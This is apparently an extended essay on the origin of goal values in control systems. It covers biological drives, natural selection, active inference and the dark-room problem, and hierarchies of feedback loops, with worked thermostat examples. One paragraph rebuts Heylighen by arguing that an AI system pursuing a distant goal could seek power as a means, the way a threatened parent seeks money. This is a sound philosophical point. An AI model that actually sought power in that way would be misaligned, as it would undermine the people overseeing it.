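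The person before the bus journey has a goal that no inherited loop was pursuing at the time, but the goal appeals because of past signals from the bladder loop. A single concern can produce many such goals. Byrnes imagines a man called Joe. A mob boss has credibly threatened to kill Joe's two children in exactly ten years. Joe will try to get money, make friends with the police chief, look after his health, and avoid any drug that might make him care less. Even if a parent's love is innate, evolution did not give Joe a target for his relations with the police.

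Byrnes also doubts that all pleasure comes from correcting errors. Claiming that a joke corrects a shortage of laughter, or that a beautiful view corrects a shortage of beautiful views, adds a target for each pleasure after the event and explains none of them. Byrnes thinks even the brain's hunger cells have no clear comparator. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge a related limit, since their theory covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates and leaves out novelty and company. If Byrnes is right, selection has supplied some drives that have a direction but no target value.

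A learned value can also serve as the target of an ordinary loop. Verduzco-Flores, Dorrell and De Schutter (2020), in *A differential Hebbian framework for biologically-plausible motor control*, simulated networks of neurons that control a pendulum. The signal for the pendulum's angle jumped whenever it completed a full turn, which simple feedback cannot handle. They added a component that learned from reward which version of the angle the loop should use. They point out that this generally makes learning easier, because the learner has to find only the desired value and the feedback loop brings the system to it. A hierarchy could therefore acquire new targets through reward, without Powers's reorganization, as long as something determines what counts as a reward.

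### Does selection end the regress?

The regress of targets ends if the top target has a source that needs no target itself. Natural selection seems to be such a source. Suppose that half the animals in a population inherit a high target for body water and half inherit a low one. In each generation, 90% of the high-target animals and 60% of the low-target animals survive to breed, and both kinds have equally large families. The ratio of high-target to low-target animals then grows by half each generation and reaches about 58 to 1 after ten generations. This happens because more of the low-target animals die of thirst before breeding, and nothing in the process compares either target with an ideal value.

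A control loop opposes disturbances, whereas if the climate changes, selection may favour a different water target and do nothing to restore the old one. This counts against treating selection as a control loop with fitness as its controlled variable. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly argues that the evolution of reward functions has no clear fixed point to approach, because learners change one another's surroundings as they learn.

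Rewards can evolve in computer simulations without anyone choosing their values. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulates agents that learn from inherited reward functions, and births and deaths determine which functions spread. When food was less dense, or moved from time to time, the agents evolved smaller rewards for motor action. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food. Too much food stopped rewards from evolving, presumably because the agents survived whatever they found rewarding.

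The rewards an animal evolves need not match what selection favours. Suppose an animal can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its number of offspring depends only on how much it eats. If only food is rewarding, the animal may take a long time to discover that it has to drink first. An animal that also enjoys water will learn sooner and eat more over its lifetime, so selection can favour a taste for water even though drinking has no direct effect on fitness.

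Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls these inherited standards "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that spits out a bitter berry survives. Without that inherited aversion, its species might have learned about the poison only through deaths. Such standards fill a gap in Keramati and Gutkin's model. In one of their simulations, a learner that started 30 units from its target never strayed more than 40 units in a million trials, because each step away brought a punishment that discouraged the next. But the learner could move only one unit at a time, and such gradual learning can't protect an animal from a berry that kills at the first bite.

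Later selectors tend to act further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while a more advanced animal sees the thorn bush and goes around it. People can imagine several futures and adopt one as a goal, which Heylighen calls "autotely". But they still choose by their existing values, so autotely explains how someone arrives at a new goal more than where the standard for choosing it came from.

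The same difficulty arises in a simulation where the standard itself changes. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, creatures revised their own reward functions during their lives. They gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmed them, and they responded appropriately to new objects. Nobody intervened while this happened, but the researchers had designed the rule that produced the new standards.

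Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines the inherited standards into one number. Heylighen denies that they combine this way, and Hamidi and Deacon (2026) give a formal reason to agree in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They regard many bodily needs as limits to respect rather than quantities to maximize. Suppose that a day's foraging carries a 2% risk of death and an animal must keep its average daily risk to 1%. The best plan is to forage on half of its days, chosen at random. No single reward, maximized on average, can require this plan. The animal should forage every day if foraging is worth more than resting, and never if it is worth less. If the two are worth the same, any mixture is equally good. At least for dangers like this one, the result supports Ashby's idea that organisms inherit limits over Powers's idea that they inherit single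 target values.

### Is an inherited target the organism's own?

Hamidi and Deacon think that appealing to evolution only postpones the problem. Reward depends on bodily targets, the targets depend on evolution, and evolution depends on things that already survive and reproduce. They agree with Rafiee and Sutton that a program's standards are borrowed from its designers, even if the program is rewarded for curiosity. An animal's goals cannot belong to evolution, because evolution has no goals.

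Hamidi and Deacon end the chain with self-maintenance, as the followers of Jonas do, but try to explain how it could begin. In their model, one chemical process makes catalysts that help to produce one another, and another assembles molecules into a container. Either process alone soon uses up the conditions it needs. If the catalysts also produce the material for the container, the container keeps them together, and they can rebuild it after damage. Hamidi and Deacon hold that such a unit can succeed or fail on its own behalf. They accept that this is only a necessary condition for agency and falls well short of explaining human agency.

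Hamidi and Deacon's chain combines the question of what gave a target its value with the question of what makes missing the target bad for the animal. Selection can answer the first question without an account of the origin of life, because the earliest thing that copied itself needed causes but not a target. Hamidi and Deacon have a stronger case on the second question, since a record of which animals left descendants does not establish for whom anything is good or bad. Their own answer, self-maintenance, addresses that question but leaves a target's exact value open.

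Heylighen uses the same distinction to argue that language models have no motive to seek power. Developers and users select the models for usefulness, so the models acquire preferences but have no inherent values. The inference is weak, because a system can have a reason to seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Joe, for example, wants money and influence only because he wants his children to live. An AI system working towards a distant goal could have a similar reason to seek power, even if its user chose the goal.

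Suppose a machine assembles an exact copy of a thirsty rat. The copy has no ancestors, but it has the same target for body water and looks for a drink just as the original does. If its thirst is as much its own as the original's, then ancestry explains how rats came to have the target but doesn't make it theirs. Someone who thinks ancestry is essential would have to say that the copy drinks without having any goal, even though it is internally identical to the original.

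The target also cannot belong to the organism simply because it benefits the organism. Keramati and Gutkin note that survival may be only a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. A parent bird that risks its life to draw a predator away from the nest is following a drive that selection favoured because of its effect on the chicks. The drive may well shorten the parent's life, but the parent, not natural selection, is still the one trying to protect the chicks.

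## The view that targets are predictions

Keramati and Gutkin model an animal's target for body water and its forecast of what a drink will do as different kinds of quantity. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston and many colleagues developed a theory called active inference, whose supporters think that both are predictions. On their view, a thirsty animal's brain predicts that the body will have enough water, and the animal drinks to make the prediction come true.

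Active inference is one of the predictive processing theories. According to these theories, the brain has a model of what causes its sensations and uses it to predict what it will sense next. The difference between the predicted signal and the actual one is the prediction error, which the brain tries to keep small. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026), a review of the textbook of the same name, describes two ways to do this. The brain can correct the model, as when someone looks again at what seemed to be an apple and sees that it is a frog, or change the world, as when someone who is too warm opens a window.

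### A thermostat that expects 20 degrees

Suppose a thermostat "expects" 20 degrees, only in the sense that its model of the room makes 20 the most probable temperature. Its sensor reads 12. If the device gives the sensor three times as much weight as the model, its best estimate of the true temperature is (3 × 12 + 20) / 4 = 14. The estimate then differs from the sensor reading by 2 degrees and from the model by 6. Changing the estimate cannot remove both errors, but if the furnace warms the room to 20, the reading and the estimate both become 20, matching the model.

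The expectation therefore has the same effect as a dial set at 20, as long as the device does not revise it to match its readings the way a forecaster would.

Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, rule out such revision for some expectations. They propose that humans are born expecting a body temperature of around 37 °C and certain levels of oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose. The model holds these expectations with infinite confidence, so experience can't change them, while the rest of the model keeps learning. The theory calls these expected observations preferred outcomes, and Da Costa and colleagues describe them as an "optimism bias" because the model gives extra probability to what the animal needs.

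*Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) gives the example of an overheated animal, which can update its model to infer that it is hot, or look for shade. In practice it has to do both, since it has no reason to look for shade until it has registered that it is hot. Active inference writes both the estimated and the expected temperature as probabilities, but the animal uses the estimate to register its current state and the expectation as its target.

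### Risk and ambiguity

A thermostat responds only to its present error. To choose between plans, a system has to compare the errors it expects from each one, and active inference does this with a quantity called expected free energy.

The theory measures the surprise of an observation as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. An observation with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. Calculating surprise exactly is often impractical, so the theory works with variational free energy, which equals the surprise plus a penalty for the inaccuracy of the system's estimate of what caused the observation. Variational free energy concerns observations that the system has already made. Expected free energy, G, scores a plan by its likely results, and lower scores are better:

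G = risk + ambiguity

risk = sum over outcomes of Q(o) × ln [Q(o) / P(o)]

ambiguity = sum over states of Q(s) × H(s)

Here o is an outcome the system may observe, and s is a hidden state of the world it has to infer. Q(o) and Q(s) are the probabilities the system forecasts for them if it follows the plan. P(o) is the probability its model assigns to the outcome in advance, whatever the plan, so P contains the preferred outcomes. H(s) measures how uncertain the outcome would still be if the system knew the state was s.

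Risk is the gap between what the plan will probably bring and what the system prefers. Ambiguity is high if the plan leads to places where observations reveal little. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in the dark, which reduces ambiguity. The preferences appear only in the risk term. (Da Costa and colleagues also give a version of risk in which the preferences concern hidden states.)

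Suppose a fox can stay in its den or go out to hunt. If it stays, it has a 10% chance of a meal, because its mate may bring one. If it hunts, the chance is 50%. The fox knows where it will be in either case, so it is uncertain only about the meal. Its model gives a meal a probability of 90%. The risk of hunting is then 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.511, and the ambiguity of hunting is ln 2, or 0.693.

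| Preferred outcomes | Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal 90%, no meal 10% | Stay | 1.758 | 0.325 | 2.083 |
| Meal 90%, no meal 10% | Hunt | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| Meal 10%, no meal 90% | Stay | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Meal 10%, no meal 90% | Hunt | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |

The first fox should hunt, although the den is less ambiguous. The second fox, in the last two rows, differs only in its preferred outcomes, and it should stay in its den and go hungry. Many versions of the theory make the probability of each plan proportional to e to the power of −G. The first fox then hunts 71% of the time, and the second stays in its den equally often.

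If the model assigns equal probability to a meal and no meal, both plans score 0.693 and the fox has no reason to choose either. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes the general case, in which a system without preferences chooses whatever it expects to give it the most information. This fox has nothing to learn about its own location, so curiosity doesn't favor either plan.

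*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) observes that the expected free energy formula is supported mainly by its intuitive plausibility. The paper examines two ways to derive the formula's various forms from a single definition, one of which allows only preferences that are compatible with the system's model of how states produce observations. The hunting fox would break that rule because its model gives it at most an even chance of a meal wherever it goes, so no preference about where to be could imply a 90% chance of eating. An ordinary target has no such limit, since anyone can set a thermostat to a temperature that its furnace will never reach.

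### The dark room

If animals act to minimize surprise, they should apparently look for an empty, dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unpredictable would happen. But animals explore and play. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this "dark room problem" as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

The theorist Chris Thornton presents the dark room problem as a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how variable the sensory signals are, the theory has definite content but predicts that animals will behave stupidly. If surprise depends on whatever model an animal has, the problem goes away, but the theory seems true by definition.

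Friston accepts that surprise depends on the model. A football supporter who arrives at an empty stadium receives very uniform signals but is still surprised. If a person's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and light 99%, every moment in the dark has a surprise of 4.6 and every moment in the light has a surprise of 0.01, so the dark room is the worst place for that person. Humans have evolved to expect food, warmth and movement, so an empty room soon becomes surprising. A dark room has little surprise for animals that have evolved to live in caves.

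*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states the reply formally. The dark room minimizes H[S], the average surprise of the signals taken by themselves, but the theory concerns H[S|m], their average surprise given a particular model m.

Lundh answers a 2024 version of the objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued that there is more to life than reducing surprise. Lundh replies, as Friston does, that a person who enters a dark room will turn on the light, because that resolves uncertainty about what is there. This explains why people look around but not why they leave to eat, since a well-lit room that someone has thoroughly explored is also unsurprising. To explain why they leave, the model has to include a preference for eating. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise finds that systems with and without preferences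 settle in different places, and relies on the preferences to explain why the animal leaves the room.

Defenders disagree about how to describe this expectation. Some say that people leave the room because they are optimistic about finding something useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that an animal which preferred dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about finding one. That is a good reason to treat "optimism bias" as a technical label for expecting preferred outcomes, which could be dismal.

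### Where the expectations come from

The reply defeats the original objection, because the dark room is not the least surprising place for every model. But it puts the target into the model, which leads to the second half of Thornton's dilemma. He imagines four robot cameras at a football match, all of which minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. The second does nothing. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, because it assigns a high probability to the flag's pattern. The fourth detects an elephant on the pitch and flees.

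Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would keep the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Andy Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, points out that this assumes a job for the robots and a period over which to average, and that many species share a wood and each succeeds in its own way. Friston replies that the only job is to keep free energy low over time, and that biologists could in principle rank the woodland animals by their average surprise. Such a ranking would not explain much about the animals' goals. Comparing an owl's average surprise with a beetle's would not show that the owl expects to eat mice because it descends from owls.

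Friston also concedes that part of the principle is a deliberate tautology, since "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist." He compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself describe the course of a river. Clark concludes that the task becomes explaining how humans came to have these expectations. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several problems, including whether such a general theory has any empirical content and whether it can specify the environment an animal will seek.

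More accurate prediction would not fill the gap. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll described a tick that waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, which mammals give off. It then lets go and often lands on an animal whose blood it can drink. If it misses, it has a long climb back, so it needs a reliable signal. But a tick that detected mammals equally well and held on to its plant would predict just as accurately. The two ticks differ in what they do with the prediction, and the second tick's behaviour counts as a failure only because ticks need blood.

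Researchers who build active inference systems have to supply the preferences themselves. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested four ways of doing so with simulated agents in a grid of nine squares. Each agent started in the top left corner, and its preferred outcome was the bottom right. It planned four moves ahead, which gave it 256 possible plans, six of which reached the goal. The researchers varied whether agents had a single final goal or a preferred square for each step, and whether the preferences put nearly all the probability on one square or spread it over several. They tested each design with ten agents, each making 200 attempts.

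When the agents had a definite square to aim for at every step, all ten succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents with only a final goal took longer to learn and kept making mistakes, although they eventually found all six routes and learned more about the grid. The researchers had also chosen the square for each step.

Because of a peculiarity in the formula, agents with only a final goal sometimes gave a good risk score to plans that did not reach it. They had rarely tried these plans, so their forecasts of where the plans led were vague. A vague forecast gives the preferred square at least some probability, which makes its risk lower than that of a confident forecast of the wrong square. The agents could therefore favour a plan because they did not know where it led. Trying it showed them, so the flaw also led them to explore, as curiosity would.

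Torresan and colleagues conclude that goal-directed behaviour does not follow from minimizing free energy alone. Someone has to specify the preferences in advance, which they consider equivalent to designing a reward function. They mention exceptions in which a system learns its preferences, for example from experts, but then the experts need preferences of their own. A system that learned to prefer whatever it usually observed would come to prefer a dark room if someone kept it in one for long enough.

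*Active Inference* (2026) argues that the theory keeps the ordinary distinction between beliefs and desires, because the model represents preferences explicitly and separately. The fox example supports this reading, since P can change while every forecast stays the same. If so, calling a target a "prediction" describes the form in which the system holds it but doesn't explain why it has the value it does. Friston and Da Costa both use evolution to explain the values of bodily targets, as do Keramati and Gutkin.

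The new description is still useful because it puts a meal and a piece of information on one scale, so a single score can determine when an animal should eat and when it should look around first. It also leads to the hypothesis that the same brain machinery carries both targets and forecasts. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing against measurements. Lundh doubts that the description suits every organism. A bacterium swims towards food, but Lundh thinks a single cell lacks what it would need to have beliefs about what is likely.

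### Predictions passed down a hierarchy

In the hierarchical version of the theory, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, which sends back the prediction error. To pick up a cup, a person's brain predicts the feeling of already holding it. The hand is not yet holding the cup, so the prediction is false, and lower layers remove the error by moving the arm. The prediction has the same role as a target in Powers's hierarchy, and the textbook that Lundh reviews itself makes the comparison with Powers.

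The two theories differ in what a layer can do with an error. A loop in Powers's hierarchy acts until its perception matches its target. A layer in a predictive hierarchy can also send the error upwards and get the prediction changed. The outcome depends on the confidence, or "precision", that the system assigns to each signal. The arm moves if the system assigns more confidence to the prediction about the hand than to the evidence that the hand is empty; if it assigns more to the evidence, the person perceives an empty hand. Whether a downward signal works as a target or as a forecast therefore depends on these levels of confidence as well as on how the layers are connected.

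In *How higher goals are constructed and collapse under stress*, Goekoop and de Kleijn (2021) combine this approach with Powers's. They model organisms as stacks of control systems in which each level resets the targets of the one below, and infer that every organism must have some "highest goals". The regress argument leads to the same conclusion. Goekoop and de Kleijn place models of the organism itself, its social world and the norms that connect the two at the top, but neither their paper nor the regress argument explains how the highest goals got there.

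Their more distinctive claim is that severe and lasting stress breaks down such a hierarchy from the top. A person might stop caring about a cause, then about friends, and still look for food and sleep. They regard this collapse as a common factor in episodes of mental disorder and propose ways to test that idea. If they are right, some lower targets must be able to survive without input from the highest goals, which fits the idea that bodily targets have a separate source.

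### Looking further ahead

The layers can also work at different speeds, with a lower layer completing a series of observations and actions during one step of the layer above. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to a clock, whose fast hand goes all the way round while the slow hand moves one step.

This makes long plans manageable. With four possible actions at each step, there are 256 possible four-step plans and nearly 17 million twelve-step plans. Suppose a higher layer chooses three subgoals in sequence from a list of four, and a lower layer has four steps to reach each one. The higher layer compares 64 sequences and the lower layer compares 256 for each subgoal, a total of 832.

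Beni and Friston use this reach in time to separate agents from other systems that tend towards an end. A cup of hot tea cools to room temperature, and the mathematics of free energy can describe this as progress towards a goal. But how the tea cools depends only on the present difference between its temperature and the room's. A woman who wants to drink it can consider what would happen if she drank it now, added cold milk, or took a small sip first. Under her model, a scalded tongue would be very surprising, so drinking at once ranks low among her options. A sip has some risk, but she would learn from it how hot the tea is.

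Beni and Friston hold that full agency requires temporal depth, the ability to model the results of actions one has not taken, and that many layers are not enough without it. They argue that natural selection lacks advanced agency because it works on the organisms that exist now and does not compare possible futures. They say a single cell also lacks it, even if its processes form a hierarchy.

Their criterion captures a real difference between the woman and the tea, but standard active inference only partly meets it. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that the usual formula scores fixed sequences of actions, such as "sip, then add milk." The plan "sip, then add milk only if the tea is too hot" is not a fixed sequence, because the second action depends on what the sip reveals. To represent that plan, the system also has to predict how its later choices will change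 with what it observes.

The criterion also admits some simple machines. A heating controller might compare starting the furnace at 5 a.m. with starting it at 5.30, and select the later time because the house will still reach 20 degrees by 6. It has then modelled an action that it did not take. Beni and Friston can reply that they are offering a measure, not a fixed boundary, and that the controller has very little depth. With more depth it could plan for tomorrow's weather or next month's fuel prices, but the householder would still have set the 20-degree target. Similarly, the woman with the tea may acquire new goals by thinking further ahead, such as keeping milk in the house, but she wants the milk because she already dislikes being scalded.

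## Whether a stack of loops creates targets or only passes them down

A stack of loops can produce target values that nobody chose, but in a simple stack those values all follow from the disturbances and from one target at the top, which the stack does not supply. More complicated arrangements, in which loops compete, take a target from their own past, or switch between stored targets, also depend on something the loops did not produce.

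### Two loops in one room

Take the heated room from the earlier example, where the furnace loop has a gain of 100 and the disturbance is −10. Now add a second device that senses the same room temperature and turns the thermostat's dial. Its target is 20 and its gain is 50, so it sets the dial to 50 times its own error. If p is the room temperature and r is the lower target, the one on the dial, the settled stack obeys two equations:

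r = 50 × (20 − p)

p = 100 × (r − p) − 10

Substituting the first into the second gives 5101 × p = 99,990. The room therefore settles near 19.6 degrees and the dial near 19.9.

The same steps work for any numbers. If R is the top target, D the disturbance, G1 the lower gain and G2 the upper gain, then

p = (G1 × G2 × R + D) / (1 + G1 + G1 × G2)

r = G2 × [(1 + G1) × R − D] / (1 + G1 + G1 × G2)

In the single loop, someone had to choose the target on the dial, but here the top target, the disturbance and the gains determine it.

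| Change to the case | Lower target | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.90 | 19.60 |
| The disturbance rises from −10 to 0 | 19.80 | 19.60 |
| The disturbance falls from −10 to −40 | 20.19 | 19.60 |
| The top target falls from 20 to 10 | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| The upper loop stops sending a signal | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The second loop makes the room much steadier. A ten-degree change in the weather moves the room temperature by about 0.002 degrees, compared with 0.1 degrees for the furnace loop alone. But the room is slightly further from 20 than before, because the upper loop keeps the dial near 20 only when there is an error of about 0.4. With integral action, the upper loop would remove this error by turning the dial to 20.3, or to 20.2 if the disturbance rose to 0.

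Counting variables and equations shows that the same holds for taller stacks. The single loop had two free variables, the target and the disturbance. An upper loop adds three variables (its sensed value, error and target) and three equations (for its sensor, its comparator and the step that turns its error into the lower target). Two variables therefore stay free, however many loops are added this way. In a simple chain of N loops, N − 1 of the targets are set by the loop above, and only the top one is free.

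### Wider stacks

Real hierarchies would have many loops at each level. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979), a series of magazine articles for computer hobbyists, gives a program for a small one. Three simulated muscles pull on one point from directions 120 degrees apart, and a lower loop controls the force in each. Three upper loops control the sideways force on the point, the vertical force, and the sum of the three muscle forces. Every upper loop sends its output to all three lower loops, and the connections differ only in sign.

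In the run that Powers printed, the three top targets were −30, 40 and 175. The lower targets, which nobody had typed in, settled near 59, 97 and 34. Powers then added a steady outside pull of 40 units. The muscles' efforts changed from about 54, 88 and 31 to about 65, 50 and 59, while the lower targets moved only to about 60, 93 and 37. The upper loops had in effect solved three simultaneous equations. The person running the program supplied the top targets, which Powers describes as the outputs of "3 imaginary level-3 systems (us)".

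Fowler and Turvey claimed in 1978 that a two-level hierarchy of feedback loops could not reach two different goals at once. Marken answered them in *Spreadsheet analysis of a hierarchical control system model of behavior* (1990) with a working model that has three levels of four loops each. The user enters the four top targets, and the spreadsheet calculates the other eight. Marken notes that in a real system, the top targets would come from the genes or from still higher loops. A later version, *Spreadsheet Model of a Control Hierarchy*, has six loops at each level, so the user enters six targets and the model calculates twelve.

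Marken's top loops control relations, such as whether one sensed quantity is larger than another, so their targets can only mean "true" or "false". The second-level targets in the printed example are −11.6, 50.2, 20.0 and 15.6, but all the required relations would still hold if 50.2 were 60. A top loop has no error once its relation holds, so the exact numbers also depend on the loops' gains, speeds and starting values. A stack can therefore add detail that its top targets leave open, turning "keep this above that" into a particular number, though someone still had to choose the relation.

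Circumstances can add detail too. In Powers's example, a person intends to enter a house, and their next goals depend on whether the front door is open, closed or locked. If it is locked, they may look for a key, which was not their goal a minute earlier. The locked door leads to that goal only because they already intended to go in.

### Two targets for one variable

The three muscles can satisfy three independent targets, but not a fourth. The top targets in the printed run require a force of about 54 in the first muscle, so adding a loop with a target of 70 for that force would make the loops work against one another.

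The simplest conflict has two loops and one variable. Suppose that a room has an air conditioner with a target of 18 and a heater with a target of 24, both with a gain of 100, and that the room would be at 0 degrees with both switched off. Then

p = 100 × (18 − p) + 100 × (24 − p),

which gives p = 4200 / 201, or about 20.9. Neither machine has that temperature as its target. The air conditioner removes about 290 units of heat while the heater supplies about 310, and the difference keeps the room at 20.9.

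A single loop with a target of 21 and a gain of 200 would hold the room at the same temperature and respond to the weather in the same way. An experimenter who disturbed the room and measured the temperature it returned to could not tell the two arrangements apart. Measuring fuel use would distinguish them, because the single loop would use about 21 units of heat instead of 600 units of heating and cooling.

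The new value is an average of the two targets, weighted by the gains. If the heater's gain fell to 50, the room would settle at about 19.9. So the pair produces a new value, but someone had to supply both targets and both gains.

In a hierarchy, such an average can become a target in the full sense. Suppose the loops with targets of 18 and 24 each have a gain of 50 and add their outputs to set the dial of one furnace loop with a gain of 100. The dial then settles at 21.0 and the room at 20.8. The furnace loop compares the room's temperature with a target that neither upper loop has. Powers expected this to be normal in the nervous system, where the target of each lowest loop is "always a compromise among the demands" of the loops above it. The upper loops can all still reach their targets if they sense independent things, as in the muscle program, but not if they sense the same thing and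 have different targets for it.

Conflict has a different result when the machines' output is limited. If the heater and the air conditioner can each move at most 50 units of heat, both run at full power between about 18.5 and 23.5 degrees, and their effects cancel out.

| Temperature with both machines off | Temperature with both on |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 |
| 22 | 22.0 |
| 30 | 23.6 |

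Inside this dead zone, the room follows the weather as if it had no machines. In his 1973 book, Powers wrote that such a pair acts like one system with a "virtual reference level" between the two real targets and a large dead zone around it. His human example is a man who wants both to be agreeable and to stand up for himself, and who drifts in between. If someone coaxes him far enough towards being pleasant, he feels manipulated and makes a cutting remark, but if unfair treatment provokes him into speaking firmly, he feels remorse and softens his words with an apology.

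*Cost of Conflict*, an online demonstration, puts a person in a similar position by having them try to control both the horizontal and the vertical position of a square on a screen when the two aims conflict. The errors stay large, and it can feel as though the outside forces pushing on the square are in control. That fairly describes the dead zone, where nothing opposes a disturbance. The "virtual" level is therefore the middle of a range, not a value that the pair defends. Only the pair without limits, or with limits too high to matter, produces something that works as a target.

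### A target made from the loop's own past

A loop can also calculate its target from its own readings, like the earlier thermostat whose target moved halfway towards each reading until the house was unheated. Suppose the thermostat, still with a gain of 100, instead sets its target to a running average of the room's temperature, weighted towards roughly the last day. The room and the target have both been at 20 for a long time with no need for heat. Then the weather changes, and the room would fall to −10 with the furnace off.

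| Length of the cold spell | Target at the end | Room temperature at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19.99 | 19.69 |
| 1 day | 19.70 | 19.41 |
| 10 days | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| 100 days | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The thermostat resists a short cold spell almost as well as one with a fixed target, but during a long cold spell its target drifts toward the unheated temperature. The drift is slow because the loop keeps the readings that go into the average close to the target. While the furnace works, the reading differs from the target by only 1/101 of the gap between the target and the unheated temperature. The target therefore takes about 101 days to move about as far as it would in one day if the room were unheated.

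This case breaks the rule that one target in a chain stays free. Someone has to set the target on the first day, but after a year less than 3% of that setting's effect remains. Two identical thermostats, one in Norway and one in Spain, would end up with different targets, though nobody chose either one. A loop like this could sit at the top of a stack and supply targets to all the loops below it.

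Someone must instead supply a rule for setting the target, which here is to average the temperature over about a day. A different rule would produce a different target from the same history. If the target were the highest temperature on record, for example, a record-hot afternoon would raise it permanently. Under the averaging rule, the thermostat opposes change but has no permanent target, because the average follows the climate over the years.

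The targets in Powers's hierarchy are remembered states, so they also come from a loop's past. They allow a lasting preference, because a person can keep trying to recreate one good day and ignore the hundred days since. But a higher loop has to select that day, and it needs a target of its own. The averaging thermostat needs no selector because its rule uses every past reading.

### Switching between stored targets

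A higher level can also choose among targets that already exist. Powers mentions a home thermostat with a small computer that sets it to 68 °F by day and 62 °F at night. The computer determines which target applies at any moment, but the householder supplied both temperatures and the hours.

*Hierarchical Control*, a section of an AI textbook, describes a delivery robot whose behaviour depends more on events. Someone gives the top layer a list of places to visit, such as offices and a storeroom. The top layer looks up the coordinates of the first place and sends them to the middle layer as a target, with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards that point. When the robot arrives or runs out of steps, the top layer sends the next target. An obstacle can therefore affect when the robot gets its next target and whether it reaches the current one.

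With more elaborate switching, the robot might make a journey its designers hadn't foreseen. If it had ten places on its stored list and chose each stop according to what it had just sensed, it could make 10,000 different four-stop journeys. Every stop would still come from the list, and every choice from a rule that connects sensor readings with places. The textbook suggests that a planning program could write the list, but such a program needs a goal.

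Powers thought that in people, a high level chooses among whole procedures. Someone stuck on a problem may decide that thinking will never solve it and try something at random instead. The new approach may have unpredictable results, but the person chose it to solve the same problem.

### Layers that override one another

In all these hierarchies, a higher loop acts through the loops below it. In the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks developed in the 1980s, a higher layer can instead override a lower one. For example, one layer might make a robot wander by choosing a new random direction every few seconds, while the layer above it searches for distant places to explore. When the upper layer finds one, the direction it chooses replaces the random one. Otherwise, the robot goes on wandering.

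The two designs behave differently if the top level fails. With the upper loop disconnected, the furnace in the two-level example has a target of 0, and the room cools to just below freezing. A robot built in Brooks's way would go back to wandering, because its lower layer runs without instructions from the upper one.

They also differ in what a builder has to supply. In a simple chain of Powers's kind, one target at the top is enough for any number of loops. In a subsumption stack, the builder must give each layer its own behaviour and decide which layers override which. Adding a layer gives the robot something new to pursue, such as distant places, but only because the builder designed the layer to pursue it.

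Many practical designs combine the two. The delivery robot's middle layer takes its target from the layer above, but it turns the robot left whenever the touch sensor meets an obstacle, regardless of where the target is.

### What would settle the point

Building or simulating a stack whose top target cannot be traced to its initial settings, rules or history would prove that stacking can create targets. None of the stacks above meets this standard. The top targets in the simulations by Powers and Marken are initial settings, as is the delivery robot's list, and the averaging thermostat's target comes from a rule and a history.

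The standard may be impossible to meet. Everything that happens in a computer simulation follows from its settings, rules and inputs. Random numbers add chance, as in Powers's reorganization, but a rule still determines when the random changes stop. People might also fail to meet the standard, since their goals presumably trace back to their genes, upbringing and experiences. If so, a stack's failure does not show that it lacks something people have.

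An easier test is whether a stack's top target still depends, over time, on the value its builder entered. An experimenter could start several copies in the same surroundings with different top targets and wait. Copies of Marken's spreadsheet would keep their different targets forever. Two averaging thermostats that started with targets of 10 and 30 degrees would have targets within about half a degree of each other after a year. If the experimenter then moved one to a warmer country, their targets would separate again.

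## Whether a loop needs a stored target at all

The thermostats, spreadsheets and robots described so far each have a part that holds a target, such as a dial or a list of places to visit. The regress argument depends on every loop having such a part. But some devices and organisms correct disturbances without obviously holding a target, and any targets they do have did not need to be sent from elsewhere.

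### Watt's governor

The best-known case is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in 1788. An engine that drives looms slows down when workers connect more of them, unless it gets more steam. In Watt's device, the engine turns a vertical spindle from which two metal balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

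Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, contrasts the governor with a program that the philosopher Tim van Gelder outlined for the same job. The program measures the engine's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change required and adjusts the valve. The program has to store the desired speed to make this comparison, but the governor never compares two speeds.

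Its speed comes from a balance of forces. Gravity pulls the balls down and the spin throws them outwards, so they hang at a steady angle when

cos(angle) = g / (arm length × speed²).

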